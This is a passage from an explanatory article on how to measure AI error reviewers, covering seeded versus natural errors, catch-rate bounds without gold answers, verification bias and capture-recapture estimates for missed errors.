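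The trained models still did much worse on natural errors. In multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. The Qwen model's recognition rate fell less, from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. On Sudoku, its recognition rate fell from 94% to 8%, although the coverage figures above are for multiplication only.

A likely reason is that the program planted its errors at random, while a model makes its own errors at steps that are hard for it. A model that got a step wrong the first time may well get the same result when it checks. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake.

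Tests that plant errors in the system's own correct answers, as Venkat and Anjali's did, could have a similar bias, because they cover only questions the system can answer. A reviewer built on the same or a similar model will probably find answers to those questions easier to check. The bias should be smaller if the reviewer knows things the system does not.

The models in the training study had practised on planted errors but not on natural ones, so a reviewer without such practice might show a smaller gap. The models were also very small by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial.

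Natural errors are not always hard for the model that made them to detect. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 called 82% of its own wrong answers incorrect, compared with 57% for the DeepSeek model and 10% for Claude 3 Haiku. But Li asked for these verdicts only on wrong answers, so the 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any answer incorrect.

### Mutants and real faults in software

The case for using seeded errors in place of natural ones is stronger in software testing, where people have used seeded faults for decades. A program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Each altered version is called a mutant, and testers judge a set of tests by how many mutants it detects.

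In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also exposed mutants that the other tests had missed. In 2018, however, Mike Papadakis and colleagues reported that the correlation was weak among sets of tests of the same size.

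Substitution is more likely to work here because a test runs the code and compares the output with the expected result. Whether the faulty line looks odd, who wrote it and where it appears in a conversation don't affect that comparison, so the third premise holds almost automatically. All three can influence a language model that reviews code by reading it, so the result for mutants does not extend to AI reviewers without further evidence.

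Even for tests that run the code, catch rates can depend on whether a person or a model wrote it. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) examined sets of tests that language models had largely produced and found that they missed faults in human-written code much more often than faults in model-written code. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of generating tests for complex boundary conditions. A developer who checked such tests only against a model's mistakes would overestimate how well they work on human code.

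### Whether rankings carry over

Reviewers' ranking is more likely to carry over from seeded to natural errors than their catch rates are. If seeded errors are easier for every reviewer by a similar amount, the rates are all too high but the ranking is right. The formula for the overall catch rate also shows that a reviewer that does better than the others on every kind of error will rank first whatever the mix of kinds, provided that its lead on each kind holds for natural errors too.

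The order can change when reviewers have different strengths. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 90% of calculation errors and 40% of others. Suppose a second reviewer catches 70% of calculation errors and 55% of others.

| Proportions of errors | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's (62% calculation) | 71% | 64% |
| DeepSeek's (22% calculation) | 51% | 58% |

A tester who planted mostly calculation errors would choose the first reviewer, even though the second would catch more of DeepSeek's mistakes. Reporting the catch rate for each kind of error would reveal this risk.

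CriticGPT's results also differed between inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a version of CriticGPT that lacked the search procedure they later added to produce longer critiques. This version missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive. Most of its training had been on tampered code, and it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The researchers also mention that it had received less training overall and was more cautious about making claims. The measures differed too, since raters judged whether a critique caught a specific inserted bug, but whether it covered all serious problems in the natural set. Other comparisons gave similar results on both sets. Adding the search procedure generally improved performance, and every other model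 did better than a version of ChatGPT with less training.

A reviewer's design may also match the errors in the test, as with Skepthical. Kim and colleagues developed their citation checker alongside their list of faults, so they treat its score as an upper limit and leave it out of the ranking. That is a sensible precaution whenever the designers of a seeded test also enter a reviewer.

Their results also suggest that rankings can be more stable than absolute rates when other parts of a test change. They tried four versions of a prompt with four models on 150 citations. Changing the wording alone moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed (the average rank correlation was 0.90). They varied the wording, not the errors, so this supports the general idea only indirectly. Small differences between models were less stable. Claude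 Opus 4.7 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a combined measure of precision and catch rate in May 2026 but trailed it by 0.3 percentage points in September.

Like a ranking, the direction of an effect may carry over from seeded errors to natural ones. The evidence for this is tentative and comes from two small sets of natural errors collected by Han and colleagues.

Rankings by precision are less reliable, because a correct finding that is not on the tester's list can count as a false alarm, as in SPOT. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 test items, scored findings this way. Its automatic matching can also credit wrong findings, because a finding that names the exact line of a planted error counts as a catch, whatever it says about that line.

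## Why natural errors cannot be counted without gold answers

A tester who plants an error knows where it is. In an unseeded run, the tester knows only which decisions the reviewer flagged, and each flag could be a catch or a false alarm. Three premises lead to the conclusion that the results can't tell them apart:

1. A catch is a flag on a wrong decision.
2. A decision is wrong if it differs from the correct answer to its question.
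3. An unseeded run records the decisions and the flags, but not the correct answers.
4. The record therefore fixes neither the catch rate nor the precision.

The first premise is a definition. The second is that a decision is wrong only in relation to the correct answer, so nobody can tell that it is wrong by looking at the decision alone. "Yes" can be right for one question and wrong for another. If a question has no correct answer, no decision about it can be wrong in this sense.

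The third premise holds even though a record often contains more than bare flags. The reviewer may also give a confidence score or explain the supposed error, but these are outputs of the same reviewer under test, which can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. An explanation may help an expert judge whether a flag is right, but the expert's judgment is then a gold answer that the run did not contain.

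### Three worlds with the same record

In the example used so far, the reviewer flagged 125 of 1,000 decisions and passed 875. Gold answers showed that 50 decisions were wrong and that the reviewer had flagged 30 of them. Without the gold answers, the same counts of flagged and passed decisions could have come from a system that made no errors, or from one that made 200, of which the reviewer flagged 100.

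| | 50 errors | No errors | 200 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and passed | 125 and 875 | 125 and 875 | 125 and 875 |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions passed | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 60% | undefined | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Precision | 24% | 0% | 80% |
| Share wrong among passed | 2.3% | 0% | 11.4% |

The tester sees only the first row, which is the same in every column, but the right response would be very different in each case. If the system makes no errors, the reviewer only wastes people's time. If the system makes 200 errors, most flags are right, but about one in nine of the passed decisions is wrong, which may be too many for anyone to rely on them.

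A larger run would not help. If *s* is the share of decisions that the reviewer flags, then

$$s = e\,c + (1-e)\,a$$

where *e* is the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. With a million decisions, the tester would know *s* almost exactly, but one equation can't determine three unknowns. The formula for the errors left after review does not help either, because it contains both *e* and *c*.

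Economists call this an identification problem. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) defines such a problem as one where even unlimited observations, combined with the stated assumptions, do not reveal the distribution of interest. Statistical imprecision, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows. For example, a catch rate based on ten errors has a wide interval, which more decisions would narrow. The problem created by missing gold answers takes better data to solve.

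### What checking the flags adds

Checking 125 flags is much less work than checking 1,000 decisions. Suppose that experts check every flag and find that 30 are right. The precision in this run is then 24%. But nobody has checked the 875 passed decisions, and any number *m* of them could be wrong:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{30}{30+m}, \qquad 0 \le m \le 875$$

The catch rate is 100% if *m* is 0 and 3.3% (30 of 905) if *m* is 875. The false-alarm rate could be anything from 9.8% to 100%.

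The error rate also has a range, which follows from a general formula for missing data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which he first proposed in 1989. It splits a population into the cases whose outcome somebody has observed and the cases whose outcome is missing, and lets the missing outcomes take every possible value. For wrong decisions, this gives

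$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{checked})\,P(\text{checked}) \;\le\; e \;\le\; P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{checked})\,P(\text{checked}) + P(\text{unchecked})$$

The lower limit in the example is 0.24 × 0.125, or 3%. Adding the unchecked 87.5% gives an upper limit of 90.5%. The range is always as wide as the unchecked share, so a longer run doesn't narrow it if the tester still checks only the flags.

A quantity is *partially identified* when, as here, data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) used the same approach to bound the share of people who had been infected. Medical experts believed that positive tests were nearly always right but that negative ones might be considerably less reliable, and many people had not been tested.

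A catch rate between 3.3% and 100% hardly seems worth reporting. The statistician William Cochran had a similar reaction to a cautious method for surveys with missing answers, which he had helped to propose in 1954. By 1977 he thought that the error limits it produced were too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should report wide ranges anyway, because a narrower one depends on assumptions that readers may not accept. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. A few assumptions about the example show the trade-off:

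| Assumption | Errors among the 875 passed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 875 | 3.3% to 100% |
| Passed decisions are wrong no more often than flagged ones | 0 to 210 | 12.5% to 100% |
| The system is wrong on at most 10% of questions | 0 to 70 | 30% to 100% |
| Passed decisions are wrong exactly as often as flagged ones | 210 | 12.5% |

The second row's only assumption, that the reviewer does no worse than chance, is usually reasonable. The 10% limit needs outside evidence, such as an earlier test with gold answers. The last assumption gives a single figure, but it implies that the reviewer's flags carry no information. Statisticians make the same kind of assumption when they treat missing outcomes as "missing at random", and Manski considers that assumption rarely credible outside ideal experiments.

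None of the three ranges in the table rules out a perfect reviewer. To rule one out, the tester needs evidence of at least one error among the passed decisions, for instance from an audit of a random sample. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in AI compilers, used such an audit to check 600 of the 6,729 records its initial filter had excluded. It found four failures and estimated from them that the filter had kept between 70% and 95% of the real failures.

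Testers often check only the items a model flags. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which examines the use of language-model labels in economics, says that validations usually report precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. It uses a model that labels job postings as remote or not. The model passed its precision check but missed some remote postings, and 69% of the missed postings were in the four job groups where remote work was most likely. A researcher who used the labels to compare pay within one of these groups would count some remote jobs as office jobs, and checking the flagged postings could not reveal this.

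### Verification bias in medical testing

Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. The gold standard may be a biopsy, which is unpleasant and carries some risk, so they mostly perform it on patients whose screening result was abnormal. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan:

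| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so cases the scan missed are badly underrepresented in this group.

The correction by Begg and Greenes scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. Biopsies found disease in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, so about 67 of all 100 such patients should have it. They found disease in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, which gives an estimated 50 of all 400. The corrected catch rate is 67 of 117, or 57%, down from 91% among biopsied patients. The share of healthy patients with a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%. The scan therefore misses more cases and raises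 fewer false alarms than the biopsied patients alone suggested.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to be ill as those who didn't. That could easily be false, since a doctor might order a biopsy after a normal scan because the patient has symptoms. Without the assumption, the catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 94%.

The correction is also unstable when few missed cases turn up. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases, the corrected catch rate would be 77%. It would be 87% with one case and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% because it observed no misses. A single miss would have lowered the rate to 70%.

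A tester who checks only an AI reviewer's flags has a worse problem. Every error the tester confirms is one the reviewer caught, so the uncorrected catch rate is 30 of 30, or 100%, no matter how many errors the reviewer missed. The correction can't fix this, because it requires estimating the share of wrong decisions among those the reviewer passed, and the tester has checked none of them.

Precision is less vulnerable. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. A tester can therefore measure precision by checking a random sample of flags.

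Medical researchers often failed to notice the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Four kinds of record in one audit

Calculating a catch rate requires records of both what was wrong and what the reviewer flagged. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) examines a project with planted errors and human judgments of those errors, but no record of what any detector had found.

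The project used artificial spoken reports, like those Japanese care workers give colleagues at handover, each paired with a structured note. A program planted 69 errors in 47 notes by adding false information or leaving something out. Human reviewers could then confirm or reject each planted error, shown to them as a proposal, and add other errors they noticed. In the 22 notes with a finished review, they confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 others.

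The software stored the planted errors under the name "judgeCards", as if a model acting as judge had found them. A standard scoring program would then treat the confirmed errors as catches, the rejected ones as false alarms and the added ones as misses:

$$\frac{22}{22+9} = 71.0\% \qquad\qquad \frac{22}{22+79} = 21.8\%$$

These two scores don't depend on the detector, although they look like the precision and catch rate of a cautious judge that is usually right but misses most errors. Chang and Zhu show this by replacing the detector's findings with the planted errors in the usual formulas. A perfect detector and one that never flagged anything would get the same scores.

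People accepted 71.0% of the planted errors they reviewed. This rate is a useful check on the planting, since the 29% rejected suggests that some planted changes did not create errors or that the reviewers understood the rules differently. Planted errors made up 21.8% of the final list, a share that depends on how many errors the program planted and how many others people added.

Even the first figure excludes 38 of the 69 planted errors, because they had no verdict. The overall confirmation rate would be 31.9% if reviewers rejected all 38 and 87.0% if they confirmed them all.

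The 79 added errors are not gold answers either, because only 3 of the 22 notes had two reviews and nobody had established that the reviewers had found every error. The scoring program also had a fault that could have misled people even with a real detector. It returned a perfect score when a denominator was zero, so a detector that flagged nothing would have had a precision of 100%.

Chang and Zhu recommend separate, permanent records of the planted errors, the detector's output, the human verdicts and any further errors that people find. The detector must not see the list of planted errors. With its output on record, the tester could calculate a catch rate for the confirmed planted errors. Precision would also require a verdict on every flag, and a catch rate for all errors would require a documented search for those the detector missed. If one of their conditions isn't met, they would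 report the score as "not identifiable" instead of zero or one. They audited a single private project, so their result shows that this mistake can happen but not how often.

### A stronger model as the key

A more capable model could supply the missing answers if the tester has good evidence that it is right about the same kind of question. A slow, expensive model might then provide the answer key for testing a cheap reviewer. That evidence comes from comparing the model's answers with gold answers, so the tester still needs some gold answers, but fewer.

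The main danger is that the stronger model misses the same errors as the reviewer. Suppose it flags 35 of the 50 wrong decisions in the example, including all 30 that the reviewer caught, and flags no right decisions. The reviewer would appear to catch 30 of 35 errors, or 86%, when it really caught 30 of 50, or 60%.

Knowing how accurate the stronger model is would not fully solve this. A tester who knew that the model recognises 70% of errors and raises no false alarms could work out that there are 50 errors, 15 of which the model failed to recognise. The reviewer might have flagged any number of those 15, so its catch rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) proves bounds of this kind for medical tests.

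Using several models helps less if they are related. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four models tried to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong, and all four chose the same step in only 8 of 70 cases. The two judges based on GPT-6 agreed with each other far more often than either did with GPT-5.5 or o3. They tended to place the error early, while the other two tended to place it late or find no mistake. The paper concludes that the judges represent two lineages with different biases rather than four independent opinions, and that an answer key built by combining them depends on the balance between the lineages.

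An answer key can even come from the judges under test. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for a model judge on 600 answers. The researchers took the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of the designs agreed, and settled only the remaining 47 answers by hand. On the 429 answers where all 60 designs agreed, every design was right by definition, so an error they all shared would go undetected. Such errors were probably rare in this study, because each judge saw a verified reference answer and only had to compare the answer with it. Shared mistakes could be much more common among reviewers without a reference answer.

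In these cases, the tester measures agreement. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes that testers choosing a model judge want to know which judge is accurate, whereas agreement scores measure whether two sources label items consistently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) would reserve the term "sensitivity" for tests in which clinicians set the reference labels in advance and independently of the judge. For other tests, it would have testers report only the percentage of agreement. The article also describes a test in which model judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when asked for a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

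A model's verdict also depends on how strict it is. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI scribes, products that turn medical consultations into written records. The share of the same notes flagged as faulty was 28% under one review standard and 97% under another. If a stronger model provides the answer key, its developer or the tester has to choose a standard, and the reviewer's catch rate will depend on that choice.

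### Errors that prove themselves

Some errors can be found without a gold answer. Suppose a system outputs the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The formula gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can confirm that the claim is false by checking the arithmetic, without an expert's verdict.

This objection holds for the errors it covers, and finding them can narrow the bounds on the catch rate. If 12 of the 875 passed decisions turn out to have counterexamples, the reviewer missed at least 12 errors. Its catch rate is then at most 30 of 42, or 71%, instead of 100%. The lower limit remains 3.3%, because the other 863 decisions could still be wrong even if no one finds a counterexample to them.

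The lower limit rises only if the check can also show that a decision is right. A program can do this for some tasks, such as sorting a list, where it can confirm that the order is correct and no item is missing. It then produces a gold answer for every decision, so the tester can measure the catch rate exactly.

A failing software test is less conclusive than a counterexample because the test is part of an answer key and may itself be faulty, as many tests in SWE-bench Verified were.

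### Planted errors in place of a key

Seeding removes the need for a full answer key only when measuring the catch rate on planted errors. Litvak sums up the result of his psychology benchmark, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, as "Recall is now measurable; precision is not".

Even the record of planted errors can be incomplete. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which models audited the work of AI agents, including trading agents, for violations of fixed rules. In an earlier version, one change to a record broke two rules, but the answer key listed only one, so a model that correctly reported the other lost precision. The researchers corrected the key and wrote one program to create the new tasks and another to check them against all the rules. They could do this because every rule was precise enough for a program to check.

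The catch rate on planted errors also doesn't tell us how many natural errors there are. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors in a separate test. The ordinary run could still contain no natural errors, 50 or 200, because the planted errors don't measure how many mistakes the system made or which flags were right. The reviewer may also catch a different share of natural errors, as the tests of CriticGPT and the database system showed.

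In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best reviewer caught 71.6% of them. They also offered a reviewing tool to the public and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and the most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial remarks. These votes give some indication of how useful the comments are, but they are a weak substitute for checking precision, since a user may like a mistaken comment or dislike a correct one. They also give no information about the catch rate, because users can't vote on errors the tool missed.

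## Estimating missed errors with a partial key or none

If a tester checks only the flags, the reviewer's catch rate could be anywhere between 3.3% and 100%, because nobody has checked the 875 decisions it passed. Gold answers for all 875 would determine the rate. It takes less work to estimate the number of missed errors from a random sample of the passed decisions, from planted errors, or from what other reviewers find. The less of the answer key a tester has, the more the estimate depends on assumptions about how reviewers miss errors.

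### Auditing the passed decisions

In an audit, the tester gets gold answers for all 125 flagged decisions and for a random sample of the passed ones. Suppose that 30 of the flags are right and that a sample of 175 passed decisions contains 4 errors. The sample is a fifth of the 875, so the tester estimates that the reviewer missed 20 errors in total and caught 30 of 50, or 60%. If *k* flags are right and a sample of *r* out of *P* passed decisions contains *x* errors, the formula is

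$$\text{catch rate} \approx \frac{k}{k + x\,P/r}$$

This takes 300 gold answers instead of 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the correction by Begg and Greenes, but its assumption is safer here because the tester draws the sample at random.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four errors. The 95% interval around 4 of 175 runs from 0.9% to 5.7%, which means that the reviewer missed between 8 and 50 errors and caught between 37% and 79%. (The true interval is a little narrower, since the sample covers a fifth of the passed decisions.)

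The reviewer could have missed errors even if the sample contains none. A sample this size has an 80% chance of excluding any given missed error, so it would exclude all of 13 missed errors about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). The catch rate could therefore be as low as 30 of 43, or 70%.

The tester can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by dividing the passed decisions into groups, or strata, and checking a larger share where errors are more likely. Suppose the reviewer's confidence was low for 175 of the 875 passed decisions, and those 175 contain 15 of the 20 missed errors. Checking 80 of the low-confidence decisions and 95 of the other 700 gives an estimate about as precise as checking 250 drawn from all 875.

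The tester then has to weight the results. An error among the 80 counts for 175/80, or about 2.2 errors, and one among the 95 counts for 700/95, or about 7.4. A tester who multiplied every error by five would on average estimate about 38 missed errors instead of 20, and a catch rate of 44% instead of 60%.

Auditing a random sample works badly when errors are rare. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, tried it on a list of 858 restaurants, looking for pairs of entries that referred to the same place. Only 106 of the 367,653 possible pairs did. A random 2% sample has about 7,300 pairs but on average only two duplicates, and each one found adds 50 to the estimate. About one sample in eight would contain none. The researchers drew four such samples and labeled them perfectly using the known answers, but their estimates still varied widely from sample to sample.

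The people who check the sample can also make mistakes, and the formula multiplies these. If the checkers in the example mistook two right decisions for errors, the estimate of missed errors would rise from 20 to 30 and the catch rate would fall to 50%. Chung and colleagues note that experts can check a small sample very carefully, but it may not be representative, while a large sample is more representative but harder to check without mistakes. When they hired online workers to label samples of 100 restaurant pairs, the average estimate moved further from the truth as more workers voted. This happened because the first workers had labeled some distinct restaurants as duplicates, which by chance brought the estimate closer to the right number, and later votes corrected those labels.

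### Estimating from planted errors

Harlan Mills proposed a method in 1972 that needs no gold answers for passed decisions. The tester plants errors, runs the review and counts the planted and natural errors it finds. If the review finds the same share of both, then

$$\text{natural errors in total} \approx \frac{\text{natural errors found} \times \text{errors planted}}{\text{planted errors found}}$$

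Suppose a reviewer finds 30 of 50 natural errors and 80 of 100 planted ones. The formula estimates 30 × 100 / 80, or 37.5 natural errors, which would mean the reviewer missed 7 or 8 when it actually missed 20. The estimate is too low because the reviewer caught 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the natural ones. In general, the estimate equals the true number of natural errors multiplied by their catch rate and divided by the catch rate for planted errors. If the planted errors were harder to catch, as OpenAI's contractors tried to make theirs, the estimate would be too high.

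The tester also needs to check which flags mark natural errors, because the formula uses the number of those errors found, not the number of flags. Using all 125 flags from the ordinary run would give an estimate of 156 errors.

Planting errors in programs was originally a way to train and motivate programmers, not to count bugs. Gerald Weinberg suggested it in 1970, borrowing the idea from a radar system that showed its operators artificial aircraft. He admitted that nobody could imitate real bugs as well as the system could imitate real aircraft. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports a similar objection by John Musa and colleagues, who argued that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

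If the only problem is that the planted errors come in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct for it by applying Mills's formula to each kind separately. Take a reviewer that catches 90% of calculation errors and 40% of all others, whether planted or natural, and suppose the tester planted 80 calculation errors and 20 others:

| Kind of error | Planted | Planted and found | Natural and found | Estimated natural errors |
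|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 80 | 72 | 18 | 20 |
| Other | 20 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| All errors in one calculation | 100 | 80 | 30 | 37.5 |

The separate estimates add up to 50, the correct total. This would not work if natural calculation errors were harder to catch than planted ones.

Mills also calculated how confident a tester can be after finding every planted error. If the tester planted *S* errors, found them all, and found no more than *E* natural ones along the way, the confidence that there are at most *E* natural errors is

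$$\frac{S}{S+E+1}$$

If a tester finds all 99 planted errors and no natural ones, the confidence that there are no natural errors is 99%, because a single natural error as easy to find as the rest would be the last of the 100 to turn up only one time in 100. With 100 planted errors, the confidence that there are at most 10 natural ones is 90%, and with only 9 planted errors it is 45%. But a natural error that is harder to find than the planted ones will probably turn up last, so a tester could often miss it while claiming 99% confidence that it doesn't exist.

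### Estimating mistakes in published papers

Bianchi and colleagues did not use Mills's formula, but they reported a precision of 83.2% and a catch rate of 60.0% for their checker, which allow an estimate of this kind. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 machine-learning papers. Multiplying 4.66 by the precision gives about 3.9 real mistakes found per paper, and dividing that by the catch rate gives an estimate of about 6.5 in total.

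Bianchi and colleagues call their count of flags a conservative estimate because the checker misses mistakes. But some flags are false, which inflates the count. The count is too low only if the checker's catch rate is lower than its precision, as it is for the planted mistakes. The true average would be 4.3 mistakes per paper, slightly below the count, if the checker caught 90% of natural mistakes, and 9.7 if it caught 40%.

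The mix of kinds among the planted mistakes probably does not distort the estimate much. The checker caught 66.7% of planted mistakes in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references. Estimating each kind separately, assuming the same precision for all, gives 6.3 mistakes per paper, close to the 6.5 from the overall rates. The difficulty of the mistakes within each kind matters more, but there is no direct evidence on it. The researchers planted some mistakes that anyone could notice, such as wrong arithmetic, and others that required advanced mathematics, but they could not match the difficulty of natural mistakes that nobody had found.

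Both rates also come from special groups of papers. The researchers measured precision on 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, though it reported none in most of the 2,500 papers. They measured the catch rate on only five papers, and running the checker three times on each altered copy could not make up for having so few papers.

The checker's flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. This rise shows that papers contain more mistakes only if the ratio of the checker's precision to its catch rate stayed about the same. Bianchi and colleagues ruled out longer files with appendices as the explanation by repeating the analysis on the first ten pages, where flags also increased. But the count could rise without papers getting worse if the checker raised more false alarms on recent papers, as GPT-5.1 did in the citation test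 by Kim and colleagues. Checking a random sample of flags from each year would show whether precision had changed.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If half of the second group have marks, they conclude that they marked about half the population. Mills's formula works the same way, with the planted errors as the marked animals. In 1973, according to Briand and colleagues, S. L. Basin used a second tester instead of planted errors and treated the errors one tester found as the marked ones for the other.

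Suppose two reviewers examine the same 1,000 decisions, and that experts check all their flags. The first reviewer found 30 real errors and the second found 25, including 15 that both found:

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 15 | 15 |
| First reviewer missed it | 10 | unknown |

The first reviewer found 15 of the second's 25 errors, or 60%. If it also found 60% of the errors that the second missed, then the 15 it found alone are 60% of 25, and 10 errors escaped both. The total is 50. This calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is

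$$N \approx \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. Here it gives 30 × 25 / 15, or 50.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, express the assumption as an odds ratio of 1, meaning that finding an error tells us nothing about whether the other reviewer found it too. They also tested several versions of the method in simulations. The best for two reviewers was a version by Douglas Chapman that corrects for small numbers:

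$$N \approx \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

It gives 49.4 in the example, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 60, and still gives an estimate when the reviewers find no errors in common.

The assumption fails if some errors are easy for both reviewers and others are hard for both. Suppose the reviewers still find 30 and 25 of the 50 errors, but have 20 in common. The formula gives a total of 37.5. Together they found 35 errors, so the tester would conclude that only two or three remain, when there are 15. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate would also be 20 of 25, or 80%, instead of 60%.

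The same counts would arise if a quarter of the errors were invisible to both reviewers and they found the others independently. The method would then estimate only the number of errors these reviewers could find, not the total.

The formula instead overestimates the number of errors when reviewers look for different things. If one concentrates on equations and the other on images, they may have few errors in common even if together they have found nearly all the errors. With only 10 in common, the formula would give 75 errors instead of 50.

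False alarms can distort the estimate even more. Suppose nobody checks the flags, and the second reviewer raises 100 of them, 75 of which are false. If the two reviewers' false alarms coincide only by chance, they will share about 7 or 8 of them, in addition to the 15 real errors both found. The formula then gives 125 × 100 / 22.5, or about 560 errors. Chung and colleagues found that related methods were very sensitive to false alarms, because those methods treat errors that few people report as a sign that many more remain. They got better results by tracking how often the majority verdict on an item changed as more people voted. Their method still estimates only the errors that a very large group of similar people would eventually detect.

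### Tests of capture-recapture

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. The documents had known defects that had arisen during writing. Software professionals at NASA had each searched the documents for defects independently. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects.

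The estimates were usually too low. With two or three inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to recommend. With four or five, the best versions had a median error of 5% to 16%. These versions accounted for some defects being harder to find than others, and also accounting for differences between inspectors improved the estimates little. Briand and colleagues caution that their data came from a very mature organisation, where differences in ability between inspectors seemed to matter little. The result may therefore not apply to AI reviewers with very different catch rates.

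The version that Briand and colleagues preferred uses a jackknife estimate, which in its simplest form is

$$N \approx D + \frac{k-1}{k}\,f_1$$

where *k* is the number of reviewers, *D* is the number of different errors they found and *f*₁ is the number that only one of them found. If many errors have only one finder, others probably have none. For the two reviewers with 20 errors in common, *D* is 35 and *f*₁ is 15, so the estimate is 42.5. That is closer to 50 than 37.5 was but still too low. According to the survey by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, most evaluations recommended this version.

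Other software studies also found problems with the method. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the low estimates to assumptions that software work does not fully satisfy, and propose a correction based on past experience. Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues, in *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, warn that reliable estimates can be difficult or even impossible to get with very few reviewers.

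The method may still be good enough for deciding whether to repeat a review. In the simulations by El Emam and Laitenberger, Chapman's version led to better decisions than the common practice of never repeating an inspection. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, also found the estimates useful for this purpose on documents from a student software project. Their estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, so the direction of the bias can vary.

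Capture-recapture also requires matching the two reviewers' findings, which can be difficult when they describe errors in their own words. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that it's possible to estimate the average number of errors per document from the two reviewers' counts alone. If the reviewers work independently and errors occur at random at the same average rate in every document, then

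$$\text{errors per document} = \frac{\text{mean of first counts} \times \text{mean of second counts}}{\text{covariance of the counts}}$$

The covariance measures how much the two reviewers' counts rise and fall together. If the reviewers work independently, their counts vary together only because some documents contain more errors than others. Gadrich and Katriel prove that two reviewers' counts are enough to separate the error rate from the catch rate, but one reviewer's counts are not.

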